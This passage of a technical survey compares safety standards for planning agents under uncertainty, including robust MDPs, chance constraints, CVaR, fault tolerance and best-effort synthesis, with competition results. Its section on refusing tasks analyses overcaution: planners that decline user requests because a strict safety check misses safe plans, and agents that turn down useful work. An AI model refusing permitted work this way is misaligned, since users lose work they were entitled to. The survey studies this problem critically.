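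Simply trusting the estimates is also a mistake. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, note that a policy's actual performance often differs significantly from what its designer expected, because the parameters are estimated from data. They object to the worst case because it represents only the pessimistic view. Their earlier paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (2007), proposed a percentile criterion, which judges a policy by the performance it reaches with a chosen probability, given how plausible each model is.

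**Methods of analysis.** Even with the right requirement and the right uncertainty set, a program may fail to recognise a safe policy. Chow, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2018), in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees*, consider a company that has an imperfect simulator and wants a new policy only if it is sure to do at least as well as the current one. They assume a known limit e(x, a) on the simulator's error for each state x and action a. Their cheapest method subtracts a penalty from each reward:

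penalty(x, a) = γ R_max e(x, a) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards, and R_max is the maximum reward. With γ = 0.9, R_max = 1 and an error limit of 0.1, which allows the simulator to put 5% of the probability on the wrong outcomes, the penalty is 0.9. An action that earns the maximum reward of 1 then counts as earning 0.1. A policy that still beats the current one after such penalties is certainly safe, but many safe policies will fail this test. Chow and colleagues explain that the penalty is calculated as if the best possible future were within reach from every state, which is rarely true.

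Their next method solves a robust MDP with the same error limits. Its estimate for every policy is at least as high as the penalty method's, so it approves a new policy whenever the penalty method does, and sometimes when the penalty method finds none. But its computing time grows with roughly the cube of the number of states instead of the square. If a method finds no new policy that it can prove safe, it returns the current one.

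The mining robot can suffer the same kind of loss. Chatterjee and colleagues allow their program to use an underestimate of what the robot can guarantee, since this saves computation and never breaks the promise. Suppose the program estimates the guarantee at the start as 20, when the true figure is 25. To be sure of a payment of 12, the filter must now forbid the safe mode, because by this estimate a failure would leave the robot with only 10. The robot goes straight to the sensor and averages 25 instead of 35. It loses 20 compared with guessing, half because of the guarantee and half because of the underestimate.

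### The freezing robot

A robot crossing a crowded room tests these distinctions, because its caution seems to lower its performance for the sake of safety. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the "freezing robot problem". Once the crowd is complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Growing uncertainty seems to explain this. Many planners forecast each pedestrian's path separately, and without new measurements the forecast spreads out with every step into the future. Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), illustrates this with ellipses around the pedestrians that grow until they leave no clear path. If this were the whole problem, better forecasts would solve it by narrowing the uncertainty set.

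Trautman shows that a robot can freeze in a crowd even when it knows exactly where each person will walk. Each extra person takes up more of a fixed floor area, so the robot's best path gets worse as the crowd grows. People walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot to go around them even when they would willingly let it through. Humans cross such crowds because they make room for one another, but a planner that forecasts each person separately leaves out that reaction. Its set of possible futures is therefore wrong as well as too wide, because it omits the futures in which people step aside. Perfect forecasts would narrow the set to a single future without adding the missing ones.

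Trautman's remedy is a joint model of the robot and the people. It multiplies the separate forecasts by a factor that falls sharply when any two paths come close, so futures in which everyone adjusts a little become more probable than futures with near-collisions. The robot finds the most probable joint future and follows its own path in it. Trautman rejects the simpler assumption that people will always give way, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In the joint model, if someone refuses to move, new observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation and the robot goes around.

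*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, reports a test of the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. The team collected 488 runs with several planners, and in each run the robot had to travel six metres. If the robot came within a metre of a person and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped the robot and the team counted the run as unsafe. The planner with separate forecasts was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, the joint model in 19% of 108, and a simpler version of the joint model, which used less information about where people were heading, in 28% of 89.

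The joint model thus made the robot both safer and more willing to enter the crowd. The planner with separate forecasts often tried to creep along the walls, where the robot could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting them. The comparison is limited because the operator walked within a few metres of the robot and probably influenced the crowd, and because neither planner was safe above 0.8 people per square metre. The joint model also has no worst-case guarantee, since it relies on most people cooperating.

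The team also tested a reactive planner that moved straight ahead and slowed or stopped whenever a collision seemed too likely. They tuned it to be as aggressive as it could be while always remaining safe. It could not make progress through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre, and waited for them to thin out. Human operators steering the robot by remote control got through denser crowds, but the team counted their runs as safe by design, so those runs are only weak evidence that the planner's waiting was unnecessary. Some of the planner's poor performance surely came from its inability to turn aside.

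### Refusing the task

The reactive planner could stay safe because standing still in a cafeteria is harmless. Designers of cautious agents often likewise rely on inaction being harmless, and let the agent refuse whatever it cannot do safely.

*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) adds safety constraints to a planner for software agents. In its example, an agent told to bring disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files. To prevent this, the user can give the agent a "dont-disturb" constraint, which forbids it from ever making a given condition false. A weaker "restore" constraint only requires the agent to put things back as they were by the time it finishes.

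Before adding an action to a plan, the planner checks whether the action could break a dont-disturb constraint. If it could, the planner has four responses:

- It keeps the action if the harmful effect was already true at the start.
- If the harm occurs only under some condition, it plans to make that condition false.
- It adds a step that makes the effect harmless, such as copying a file to tape before deleting it.
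- Otherwise, it rejects the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

If every remaining way to carry out a user's request would cause harm, Weld and Etzioni say that the agent should refuse. The planner does not always reach that conclusion, because forbidding actions can force it to search much deeper for a safe plan, and it may never stop. The safety check can also be too strict, so the planner may miss a safe plan. Weld and Etzioni accept this because they believe that an exact check would take exponential time in the worst case. A refusal may therefore result from the strict check even when a safe plan exists, but the user sees only that the agent declined on safety grounds.

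Restore constraints never make the agent refuse a command. The planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, then adds cleanup steps where it can. If the only way to carry out a command leaves a file uncompressed, the agent still carries out the command.

Refusing a task always satisfies the dont-disturb constraints, because they forbid only changes caused by the agent's own actions and an empty plan has no actions. In the price formula, Π_G is therefore never empty, and the user can lose at most the whole value of the task. Weld and Etzioni get this result by assuming that the agent is the only cause of change in its world. They acknowledge that this assumption is a limitation and that, as Asimov noted, inaction can be just as dangerous as action. They also consider agents that stop people from harming themselves, but expect that users would find them extremely annoying. Such an agent might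 turn down useful work and spend all its time checking for dangers.

Many systems change whether or not the agent acts, so doing nothing can be unsafe. If Jensen and Veloso's power plant is in a bad state, an operator who refuses to act leaves it there. A car that stops in the middle of a motorway lane is still in the path of the traffic behind it. The agent needs a fallback that is both safe and within reach, as the bicycle is for the commuter. A driver might keep to the lane beside the hard shoulder to be able to pull over. Chow and colleagues use the current policy as the fallback, which makes sense if the company already finds its results acceptable.

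If no fallback is certain to be safe, Π_G is empty and refusal is also risky. Suppose stopping in the lane leads to a crash one time in a thousand, while driving slowly to the next exit leads to a crash one time in a hundred thousand. A program that treats stopping as safe by definition will stop, even though stopping is a hundred times as likely to cause a crash.

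## Standards between the worst case and the average

When the spare at F is missing, no road guarantees that the driver reaches D. If each drive has a 10% chance of ending in a flat, the driver reaches D on 90% of trips by the long road and 81% by the short road. Researchers have defined several standards that are weaker than a worst-case guarantee but stricter than a good average. Most use probabilities, but two need only a list of possible outcomes. Different standards can lead the driver to different choices on the same map.

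### The best chance, or a good enough one

The closest substitute for certain success is the highest possible probability of success. Let P*(s) be the best probability of reaching the goal from state s under any policy. It is 1 at a goal and 0 at a dead end. Elsewhere,

P*(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) P*(s′)

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The search for a strong plan rejects an action if any outcome is bad, whereas this calculation averages over the outcomes. On the map, C, F and G with sound tyres all score 1, and F with a flat scores 0. E therefore scores 0.9, and so does B with sound tyres. A scores 0.81 by the short road and 0.9 by the long road, so the driver takes the long road.

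Every model with finitely many states and actions has a policy that maximises the probability of success, so a planner can always return one. But this standard ignores cost. If one drive in a thousand ends in a flat, the long road succeeds 99.9% of the time and the short road 99.8%. A driver who maximises the probability of success takes the long road for the extra 0.1 percentage points, even if it has forty more stops with spares.

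Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) study this objective, which they call MaxProb, and two looser ones in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*. In AtLeastProb, the task is to find a policy that reaches the goal with at least a chosen probability θ, or to prove that none exists. In ApproxProb, it is to find a policy whose success probability is within a chosen margin δ of the best. If θ is 0.8, the driver may take either road. If θ is 0.85, only the long road qualifies, and if it is 0.95, no policy does. If δ is 0.1, the short road qualifies because its success probability of 0.81 is within 0.1 of the best, 0.9.

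A threshold can save computation. The planner keeps an upper and a lower bound on the highest achievable probability of success, and it stops when the lower bound reaches θ or the upper bound falls below θ. Suppose θ is 95%. Once the planner finds that a flat at B or F ends the trip, its upper bound for each road is at most 90%, so it can report that no policy qualifies without examining C or G.

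Sometimes the person who sets the threshold hopes that no policy meets it. In penetration testing, a security team models an attacker trying to break into its network. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest asking whether the attacker can reach a customer data server with probability above 0.01, and the team hopes for a proof that no policy can.

### How a budget creates dead ends

Steinmetz and colleagues tested their programs on 1,089 problems from planning competitions, planning with limited resources and simulated penetration testing. Many of the problems limit the total cost of the agent's actions. They first found the smallest budget that gives any chance of success, then multiplied it by a factor between 1 and 2.

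Like the driver's deadline, such a limit can make dead ends unavoidable, because every repair uses up part of the budget. If every spare on the road map is in place, tyre changes are reliable and each action uses one unit, the smallest useful budget is three. Doubling it gives six, but the strong plan may need seven.

| Budget | Better road | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | Short | 81% |
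| 5 | Long | 97.2% |
| 6 | Long | 99.9% |
| 7 | Long | 100% |

With a budget of six, the driver fails only after getting a flat at all three stops on the long road, so a driver who accepts one failure in a thousand trips has a policy that works.

Finding the exact maximum is harder than the small map suggests. With 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem, the best programs solved 718 of the 925 loop-free problems. For the threshold objective, stopping early raised the share of problems solved by 8% when θ was 0.2 and by 7% when it was 0.9.

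### A price for failure

The user can assign a penalty to failure instead of setting a required probability of success. Kolobov and colleagues describe someone who has an expensive ticket for a concert in another city and remembers it only on the day. A business jet would almost certainly arrive in time but is very expensive. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the passenger may miss the connection. They argue that a rational agent takes the airline, since missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket.

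A penalty D for reaching a dead end captures this, but the simplest version has a flaw. Suppose the only action in a state costs ε(D + 1) and reaches the goal with a small probability ε. Otherwise it leads to a dead end. The expected cost is ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε, so the state looks worse than a dead end, although the agent might still succeed from it. Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent give up. In any state where the expected cost of continuing is D or more, the agent pays D and stops. If C(s, a) is the cost of action a in state s, the lowest expected cost J satisfies:

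J(s) = min { D, min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J(s′)] }

On the map with no spare at F, suppose that every drive and every tyre change takes an hour, that one drive in ten causes a flat, and that the penalty D is also in hours. The expected time plus penalty is then 2.71 + 0.19D for the short road and 3.99 + 0.1D for the long road. The driver gives up at A if D is below about 3.3 hours, takes the short road if D is between 3.3 and 14.2, and takes the long road if D is above 14.2. The penalty accounts for how much the trip is worth, which is left out when the driver only maximizes the probability of success.

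For an ascent of Mount Everest, Kolobov and colleagues assign death an infinite penalty. Every policy that attempts the climb risks death and so has an infinite expected cost, which means expected cost cannot rank these policies. They instead maximise the probability of reaching the goal and, among the policies that do so, minimise the expected cost of the runs that succeed. They prove that any finite penalty above some threshold gives the same policies. On the map, that threshold is 14.2 hours. They know of no principled way to choose a large enough penalty in advance, but in their tests on 21 problems a penalty of 500 always gave the right policy, at least ten times faster than the exact method.

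The Everest example also exposes a weakness in the rule. The example equates maximising the chance of reaching the summit with minimising the chance of a fatal accident, which is correct only if every expedition ends in one or the other. But a climber can also turn back in good health, and one who considered death infinitely bad would stay at home.

A finite penalty does not guarantee any limit on how often the agent fails. In another of their examples, one action costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time, and another costs 3 and always reaches the goal. With a penalty of 4 for the dead end, both have an expected cost of 3, so the planner may choose either.

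### A limit on the chance of failure

Under a chance constraint, the agent looks for the best-performing policy among those that fail with a probability of at most Δ. If failure means being stranded, a driver in a hurry may take the short road when Δ is 20%, because the risk there is 19%. At 15% the driver has to take the long road. At 5% the driver has to stay at A, which satisfies the constraint without making the trip. If the constraint instead required a probability of arrival of at least 95%, no policy would satisfy it, because a driver who stays at A never arrives. Some shields, the components that block a learning agent's unsafe actions, also use a limit on risk.

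The limit may apply to each step or to the whole mission. On the short road, neither risky drive has more than a 10% chance of stranding the car, but together they have a 19% chance. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) distinguishes these cases and warns that engineers use the term "joint chance constraint" for both. Anyone told that a system meets a 1% joint constraint therefore needs to know how much of the mission the 1% covers.

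A mission-wide limit on the probability of failure is harder to compute with. Ono, Pavone and colleagues explain in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* that existing methods for constrained problems need a constraint that adds up step by step, as fuel use does, and the probability of ever failing does not. One remedy is risk allocation, which divides the total allowed risk Δ among the steps. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) compares this to dividing a scarce resource, because the planner can give more risk to the steps where doing so reduces cost the most.

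Adding up the separate risks slightly overstates the total. On the short road they add up to 20%, but the true total is 19%, so a planner with a limit of 19.5% would reject a road that meets it. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes work for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory that turns the constraint into a penalty in the cost function. The user sets the limit and the algorithm works out the penalty, so nobody has to guess how heavily to penalize failure. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (Schmid, 2026) also uses dynamic programming, and derives bounds on how much safety a policy loses when the program divides a continuous space into a grid.

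An agent that replans as it goes can break a risk limit even if each of its plans meets it. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) gives the example of a car that has to take two curves as fast as possible with at most a 10% risk of crashing. Its first plan uses all the risk on the first curve and takes the second one slowly. If the car gets through the first curve, it replans with a fresh allowance of 10% and takes the second curve fast too. Each curve then carries a 10% risk, so the risk for the whole trip is 19%. To stay within the limit, the planner has to count the risk it has already taken, even if that risk did no harm.

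### The average of the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for the size of failures, which a limit on the probability of failure does not. It is the average loss over the worst fraction t of outcomes, where the user chooses t. In *Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, Meggendorfer (2022) recommends it for tasks that happen only once, such as planning a Mars rover's path, where good runs cannot make up for a bad one.

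His example is a task that costs 2 with probability 20%, 5 with 35%, 7 with 25%, 8 with 5% and 9 with 15%. For t = 40%, the worst outcomes are all the 9s, all the 8s and enough of the 7s to make up 40%. Their average is (0.15 × 9 + 0.05 × 8 + 0.20 × 7) / 0.40 = 7.875, compared with 5.65 over all outcomes. As t approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst case, and at t = 1 it equals the expected cost.

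A simpler measure, value at risk, is the cost at the threshold where the bad outcomes begin, which is 7 in this example. It would still be 7 if the 9s became 9,000s. An agent that minimises value at risk can therefore accept a very bad tail for a small gain elsewhere.

Meggendorfer proves that an optimal policy for CVaR exists, provided that some policy reaches the goal with probability one. With no spare at F, no policy does, and an infinite cost for being stranded would make the CVaR of both roads infinite. The driver first has to put a finite cost on failure. Suppose a stranded trip counts as ten hours in total and each action again takes one hour:

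| Share of trips counted | Short road (hours) | Long road (hours) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.33 | 4.78 | Short |
| Worst 20% | 9.65 | 7.55 | Long |
| Worst 5% | 10 | 10 | Tie |

The roads tie because more than 5% of trips on either one leave the driver stranded, so the worst 5% look the same. A very cautious setting therefore gives the driver no reason to prefer the safer road.

The best policy can also be hard to carry out, because the right action may depend on the cost so far, which determines whether the run is already among the bad ones. Meggendorfer shows that an optimal policy may need memory that grows exponentially with the size of the model.

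### Counting faults instead of estimating them

Engineers often know what can break but not how frequently it will. *Fault Tolerant Planning* (Jensen, Veloso and Bryant, 2004) divides the effects of each action into a primary effect, which normally happens, and secondary effects, which are faults. A plan is n-fault tolerant if it reaches the goal in every execution with at most n faults. The paper's example is a two-engined aircraft, which can recover from the failure of one engine but perhaps not of both.

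A planner can find such a plan by adding a fault counter to each state, ignoring secondary effects once the counter reaches n, and running the backward search for strong plans. The result is a strong plan for a world in which at most n faults occur. Domshlak's *Fault Tolerant Planning*, a later paper on the problem's complexity, places the approach between "extreme pessimism" and "extreme optimism" about the outcomes of actions.

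Each flat on the map counts as a fault. With all the spares in place, the long road tolerates a flat at every stop. If F has no spare, the long road is not guaranteed to tolerate even one flat, because the first may happen there. The short road also tolerates none, so this standard does not help the driver choose between a 90% and an 81% chance.

Suppose the driver gets a bigger car that carries one spare, while F still has none. The long road then always works. The short road tolerates one fault, since it fails only if the driver gets a flat at both B and C, which happens on 1% of trips. Jensen and colleagues define the best n-fault tolerant plan as the one with the shortest worst case. For n = 1 that is the short road, which takes at most four actions, compared with five on the long road. The long road is chosen only if the driver requires tolerance of two faults.

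The safety a given n provides depends on the plan's length and the fault rate. In a plan with 20 actions, each with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of a fault, two or more faults occur on about one run in 5,000. With 1,000 such actions, they occur on about a quarter of runs. Tolerating one fault is therefore a much stronger guarantee for the short plan than for the long one.

A plan that tolerates even one fault may not exist. When Jensen and colleagues modelled Deep Space One, a NASA spacecraft, they could include only two of the four original errors because the spacecraft's electrical system had too little redundancy. They found this encouraging because it showed that their standard was much stronger than a weak plan's. *Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* describes a less demanding approach, which plans for a bounded number of faults and keeps replanning during execution. This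 can bring performance close to the optimum.

### Best effort

Without a spare, the driver has no strong plan, but some policies are still clearly foolish. For example, a driver who reaches F with sound tyres and parks there for good gives up a guaranteed arrival. *Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) defines a standard that rules out such policies without using probabilities.

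The environment follows one of a set of possible strategies, each of which fixes how it responds to everything the agent does. One agent strategy strictly dominates another if it succeeds against every environment strategy the other does, and against at least one more. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates. Such a strategy always exists. If any agent strategies succeed against every possible environment strategy, they are exactly the best-effort strategies.

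In *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023) apply the idea to a robot that builds an arch of blocks next to a person who can move the blocks. The robot has no strong plan, because the person can always take the arch apart. An ordinary planner would report failure, but a best-effort robot keeps building in case the person lets it finish. At each point, the strategy must guarantee success if any strategy can. If none can, but success is still possible, it must keep success possible. If success is impossible, it may take any legal action. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) points out that such a strategy adapts to good luck. Once the driver reaches F with sound tyres, carrying on guarantees arrival, so a best-effort driver must carry on.

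At A, both roads are best-effort choices. The long road succeeds if the only flat comes on the way to B, and the short road succeeds if the only flat comes on the way to F, so neither dominates the other. Staying at A never succeeds, so both roads dominate it. The difference between 90% and 81% doesn't matter here, because the standard does not take into account how likely each flat is.

With the spare back at F, the long road is the only best-effort choice, however rare flats are. Best effort helps when no guarantee exists, but when one does, it therefore gives up as much as a worst-case policy.

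Finding a best-effort strategy does not take much more computation than ordinary synthesis. Aminof and colleagues prove, in a paper subtitled "Doing Your Best Is Not Harder Than Giving Up", that the two problems are in the same complexity class. In planning domains, De Giacomo and colleagues measured only a small overhead compared with searching for a strong plan.

The same idea can improve a cautious policy without lowering its worst-case value. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) shows that several policies may share the best worst-case value but perform differently in other cases. In the paper's example, an agent tries to reach a state that gives a reward. One action gets it there with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, and the agent knows only that ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case ξ is zero and both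 actions give no reward, so a planner that looks only at the worst case may pick either. The second action is better for every other value of ξ. The paper gives an algorithm for finding a policy that has the best worst-case value and that no other policy dominates.

### Objections to probabilistic standards

Small risks accumulate over many tasks, as they do over the steps of a long plan. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each task has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 independent tasks. A per-task limit on failures that sounds strict may be far too loose for a system that performs thousands of tasks a day.

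The usual reply is to set the limit for the whole period and divide it among the tasks. Keeping the total risk over 1,000 tasks to 1% means allowing about one failure in 100,000 per task. But this works only if the number of tasks is limited. With a constant risk on every task, however small, an agent that never stops will eventually fail. Keeping the total below 1% forever would require a shrinking allowance, for example one that starts at 0.5% and halves with each task. By the twentieth task, the allowance is about one in 100 million, and the agent can do hardly anything. The operator of a long-lived system therefore has to accept some rate of failure, which is reasonable when the failures are missed concerts but much harder to defend when they are deaths.

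Worst-case plans do not escape this arithmetic when the model leaves out rare outcomes. The difference is that nobody has written the risk down.

Identical systems may also fail at the same time. Suppose 1,000 copies of a program each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, at least one copy fails on 63% of days, but ten failures on one day are extremely rare. If all copies share a flaw that one unusual event triggers, all 1,000 fail together on 0.1% of days and none fail on the rest. In both cases, each copy meets the same standard and the total averages one failure a day.

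A standard for the whole fleet can distinguish independent failures from a shared flaw. Averaged over the worst 0.1% of days, the independent fleet has fewer than six failures a day and the fleet with the shared flaw has 1,000. But testing copies one at a time doesn't show how often they fail together. Fault counting has the same weakness, since contaminated fuel can stop both engines of an aircraft that can fly on one.

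A third objection is that adversaries can choose the rare case. If a program mishandles one input in a million, ordinary users seldom notice, but an attacker who finds that input can send it every time. The failure rate among ordinary users doesn't measure this risk. The worst case is the right standard here, at least for whatever the attacker controls. A designer can apply it only to those outcomes and treat the rest as chance, or use beyond worst-case synthesis, which combines a limit that must hold against every possible move with a target for average performance.

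Probability can also help against an adversary if the agent supplies the randomness. Suppose a saboteur can cause a flat tyre on only one of two roads and must choose which before the trip, and no other flats occur. If the saboteur knows which road the driver will take, the driver never arrives. If the driver picks the road by tossing a coin, the driver arrives at least half the time, provided the coin is fair and the saboteur doesn't see the result before choosing.

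The remaining objection is that the estimated probabilities may be wrong. Abate and colleagues observe that accurate transition probabilities are hard to obtain and that the best policy may be sensitive to small changes in them. Rare failures are the hardest to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million tasks, a tester needs about three million independent trials without a failure, run under the conditions of actual use.

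A decision may not need precise probabilities. Suppose each drive on the short road has a 10% chance of a flat, and the driver's estimate for the drive from E to F is also 10% but uncertain. The long road remains the better choice as long as the true chance on that drive is below 19%, almost twice the estimate. The promise of a 90% chance of arrival, however, fails as soon as the true chance exceeds 10%. A user without even rough estimates can fall back on fault counting or best effort.

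| Standard | Does a satisfying policy always exist? | What the planner must know | What the standard promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest goal probability | Yes | Probabilities of outcomes | No policy has a better chance of success, though the chance may be small |
| Goal probability of at least θ | No | Probabilities of outcomes | Success with probability θ or more |
| Finite penalty D for failure | Yes, because the agent may give up | Probabilities, action costs and D | The lowest expected cost, with no limit on the chance of failure |
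| Infinite penalty for failure | Yes | Probabilities and action costs | The highest goal probability, then the lowest expected cost of successful runs |
| Chance constraint Δ | Only if some policy, such as doing nothing, is safe enough | Probabilities of failure over the whole period that the limit covers | Failure with probability Δ or less |
| Lowest CVaR for the worst fraction t | Yes, if failure has a finite cost | Probabilities and costs, including the cost of failure | The lowest average cost over the worst fraction t of outcomes |
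| Tolerance of n faults | No | Which outcomes count as faults | Success whenever at most n faults occur |
| Best effort | Yes | Possible outcomes | No other policy succeeds in all the same cases and in at least one more |

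## Performance gaps measured in planning and optimisation

Since 2004, researchers have tested planners that guard against bad outcomes and planners that ignore them on the same problems. In the first contest, a planner that assumed nothing would go wrong beat planners that accounted for probabilities. Later tests on other problems reversed that result.

### Assuming good luck

The winning program, FF-Replan (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007), removes chance from the problem, passes the simplified problem to a fast planner called FF, and follows the plan that FF returns. Whenever an action has an unexpected result, FF-Replan calls FF again from the new state.

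The program has two versions. The single-outcome version keeps only the most probable result of each action. The all-outcomes version turns every possible result into a separate action, so FF can pick whichever result suits the plan. If changing a tyre works half the time, FF gets an action "change the tyre successfully" that never fails. Neither version gives FF the probabilities. On the road map, both would choose the short road, and neither would find a plan after a flat at B.

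The 2004 International Probabilistic Planning Competition set 20 problems. A server simulated the world, and each program had 15 minutes per problem to make 30 attempts. The single-outcome version of FF-Replan entered and won. Yoon and colleagues later ran the all-outcomes version on the same problems. The table totals their published scores, and its last column shows the best score by any other entrant.

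| Problem | What can go wrong | Single-outcome | All-outcomes | Best other entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks, delivering boxes (14 problems) | A block falls on the table, or a truck reaches the wrong city | 360 of 420 | 420 of 420 | 420 of 420 |
| Tyre problem with two routes | A flat where there is no spare ends the trip | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tyre problem with a rescue service | A flat without a spare means paying for rescue | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
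| Tower of Hanoi | Moving two discs at once can lead to a dead end | 0 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Exploding blocks | Putting a block down can destroy what is under it | 3 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sorting files | Nobody knows a file's type in advance | 14 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Air travel | Each attempt to complete a step rarely succeeds | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

In total, the single-outcome version reached the goal in 414 of 600 trials and the all-outcomes version in 532. The best rival without hand-written advice about the problems or a way to learn from them reached it in 256. A planner with hand-written advice reached it in 420, all on blocks and boxes.

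FF-Replan did well mainly on the blocks and boxes problems, where a failure adds a few extra actions but does no lasting damage. It was also fast, while most competing planners tried to solve the probabilistic problem properly and ran out of time on the larger instances.

The two tyre problems are similar, except that in one the driver can pay for rescue. FF-Replan succeeded in 7 of 30 trials without the rescue service and in all 30 with it. The score counted only arrivals, not how much the driver spent on rescues.

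Younes, who ran the competition with Michael Littman, says the exploding-blocks domain was meant to defeat replanning. In one sample problem, the best policy has to take a 30% risk of failure twice, so it succeeds 49% of the time. Replanning did badly, as intended, but every other entrant scored zero, including programs that reasoned about probabilities and could not finish the calculation.

### The 2006 problems

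The 2006 competition had nine domains with 15 problems each. FF-Replan did not enter, but Yoon and colleagues ran the all-outcomes version afterwards. Its success rate averaged 77% across the domains, compared with 54% for the official winner, FPG. It beat FPG in every domain except one.

Five of the nine domains had dead ends, and FF-Replan had the best success rate in three of those. Yoon and colleagues think it did well mainly because it could handle larger problems than planners based on MDPs. They also found that some of the dangers were mild. In the tyre domain, where FF-Replan succeeded 82% of the time, many problems needed no careful choice of route, and on others the car happened not to get a flat.

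FF-Replan's developers concluded that most competition problems did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. They called their program a strawman and hoped that others would soon beat it. They also tried a simple improvement, which simulates each available action several times, uses FF-Replan to finish each run, and picks the action with the best average result. This one-step lookahead significantly raised the program's success on the exploding blocks problems.

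### Where replanning fails

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems punish a planner for ignoring probabilities, and called them "probabilistically interesting". *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), a plain-language summary of their analysis, gives three conditions:

- More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
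- The agent's choice of action affects which path it follows.
- The agent can avoid a dead end, but not trivially. At some state on the way to the goal, one action is more likely than another to lead to the dead end, and both might still lead to the goal.

The road map with every spare in place meets all three conditions at A. The block-stacking problems do not meet the third condition because they have no dead ends.

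Their simplest example is a person stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone is certain to put the ladder back. Climbing down without it takes fewer steps but carries a 40% chance of a fatal fall. The single-outcome method leaves out the fall because it is the less likely result, so it chooses to climb down. The all-outcomes method also chooses to climb down if it looks for the shortest plan.

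A planner can keep some of the probabilities by giving each result a cost of −log *p*, where *p* is its probability. The lowest-cost plan is then the most probable sequence of events that reaches the goal. This works on the roof, because calling for help has a cost of 0 and a safe climb has a cost of −log 0.6. It fails on the road map when every spare is in place and one drive in ten ends in a flat. The most probable successful run on the short road has no flats at B or C, with probability 0.81. On the long road it has no flats at E, F or G, with probability 0.73. The method therefore chooses the short road. It ignores the runs in which the driver gets a flat and changes it, and the long road always succeeds because those runs also reach the goal.

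In *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for Online Probabilistic Planning*, Yoon, Ruml and colleagues ran the single-outcome version of FF-Replan 30 times on each of several of these problems. It got off the roof alive 19 times. On the smallest version of the triangle tireworld, the standard problem behind the road map, it reached its destination 15 times, and on two larger versions it never did. Their own planner, FF-Hindsight+, succeeded in all 30 runs on each of these four problems. On a fifth problem, about crossing a river, every planner succeeded in 20 of 30 runs, so the more careful planner had no advantage.

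The gap widens as problems get larger because each added risk without a remedy lowers the chance of success. With a 10% chance of a flat on every drive, a driver would complete a road with 20 stops and no spares only 12% of the time, but would always complete one with a spare at every stop.

### Sampling possible futures

FF-Hindsight+ improves on FF-Hindsight, an earlier planner intermediate between FF-Replan and a full probabilistic calculation. Before each action, FF-Hindsight samples possible futures according to their probabilities. It uses FF to find the best plan in each future, as if every action's outcome were known in advance, and takes the action with the best average result. An action that often leads to a dead end scores badly because many of the sampled futures contain the dead end.

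Yoon and colleagues compared the three planners on the 2004 problems, with 30 minutes for 30 attempts at each. Grouping their results by type of problem shows two opposite gaps:

| 2004 problems | Attempts | FF-Replan (single-outcome) | FF-Hindsight | FF-Hindsight+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks and boxes | 420 | 360 | 258 | 331 |
| Exploding blocks, two-route tyres, Hanoi | 90 | 10 | 63 | 63 |
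| Files, tyres with rescue, air travel | 90 | 44 | 44 | 74 |
| All | 600 | 414 | 365 | 468 |

On blocks and boxes, sampling futures lowered the score. The more careful planners spent longer on each decision and ran out of time; they did not refuse useful actions. This loss differs from the loss due to requiring a guarantee, which is measured by comparing the best policies that exist, however long they take to find. On the three problems in the second row, careful planning raised the score sixfold.

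The "plus" version is faster partly because it considers only actions that begin FF's plan in at least one sampled future. In some domains this removes almost 90% of the actions, but it can also remove the safe one. Suppose ten risky actions each reach the goal in one step half the time and otherwise lead to a dead end, while one safe action always reaches the goal in two steps. In 1,023 of every 1,024 futures, at least one risky action works and FF chooses it because its plan is shorter, so the safe action is almost never considered. Yoon and colleagues describe this flaw and accept it for speed.

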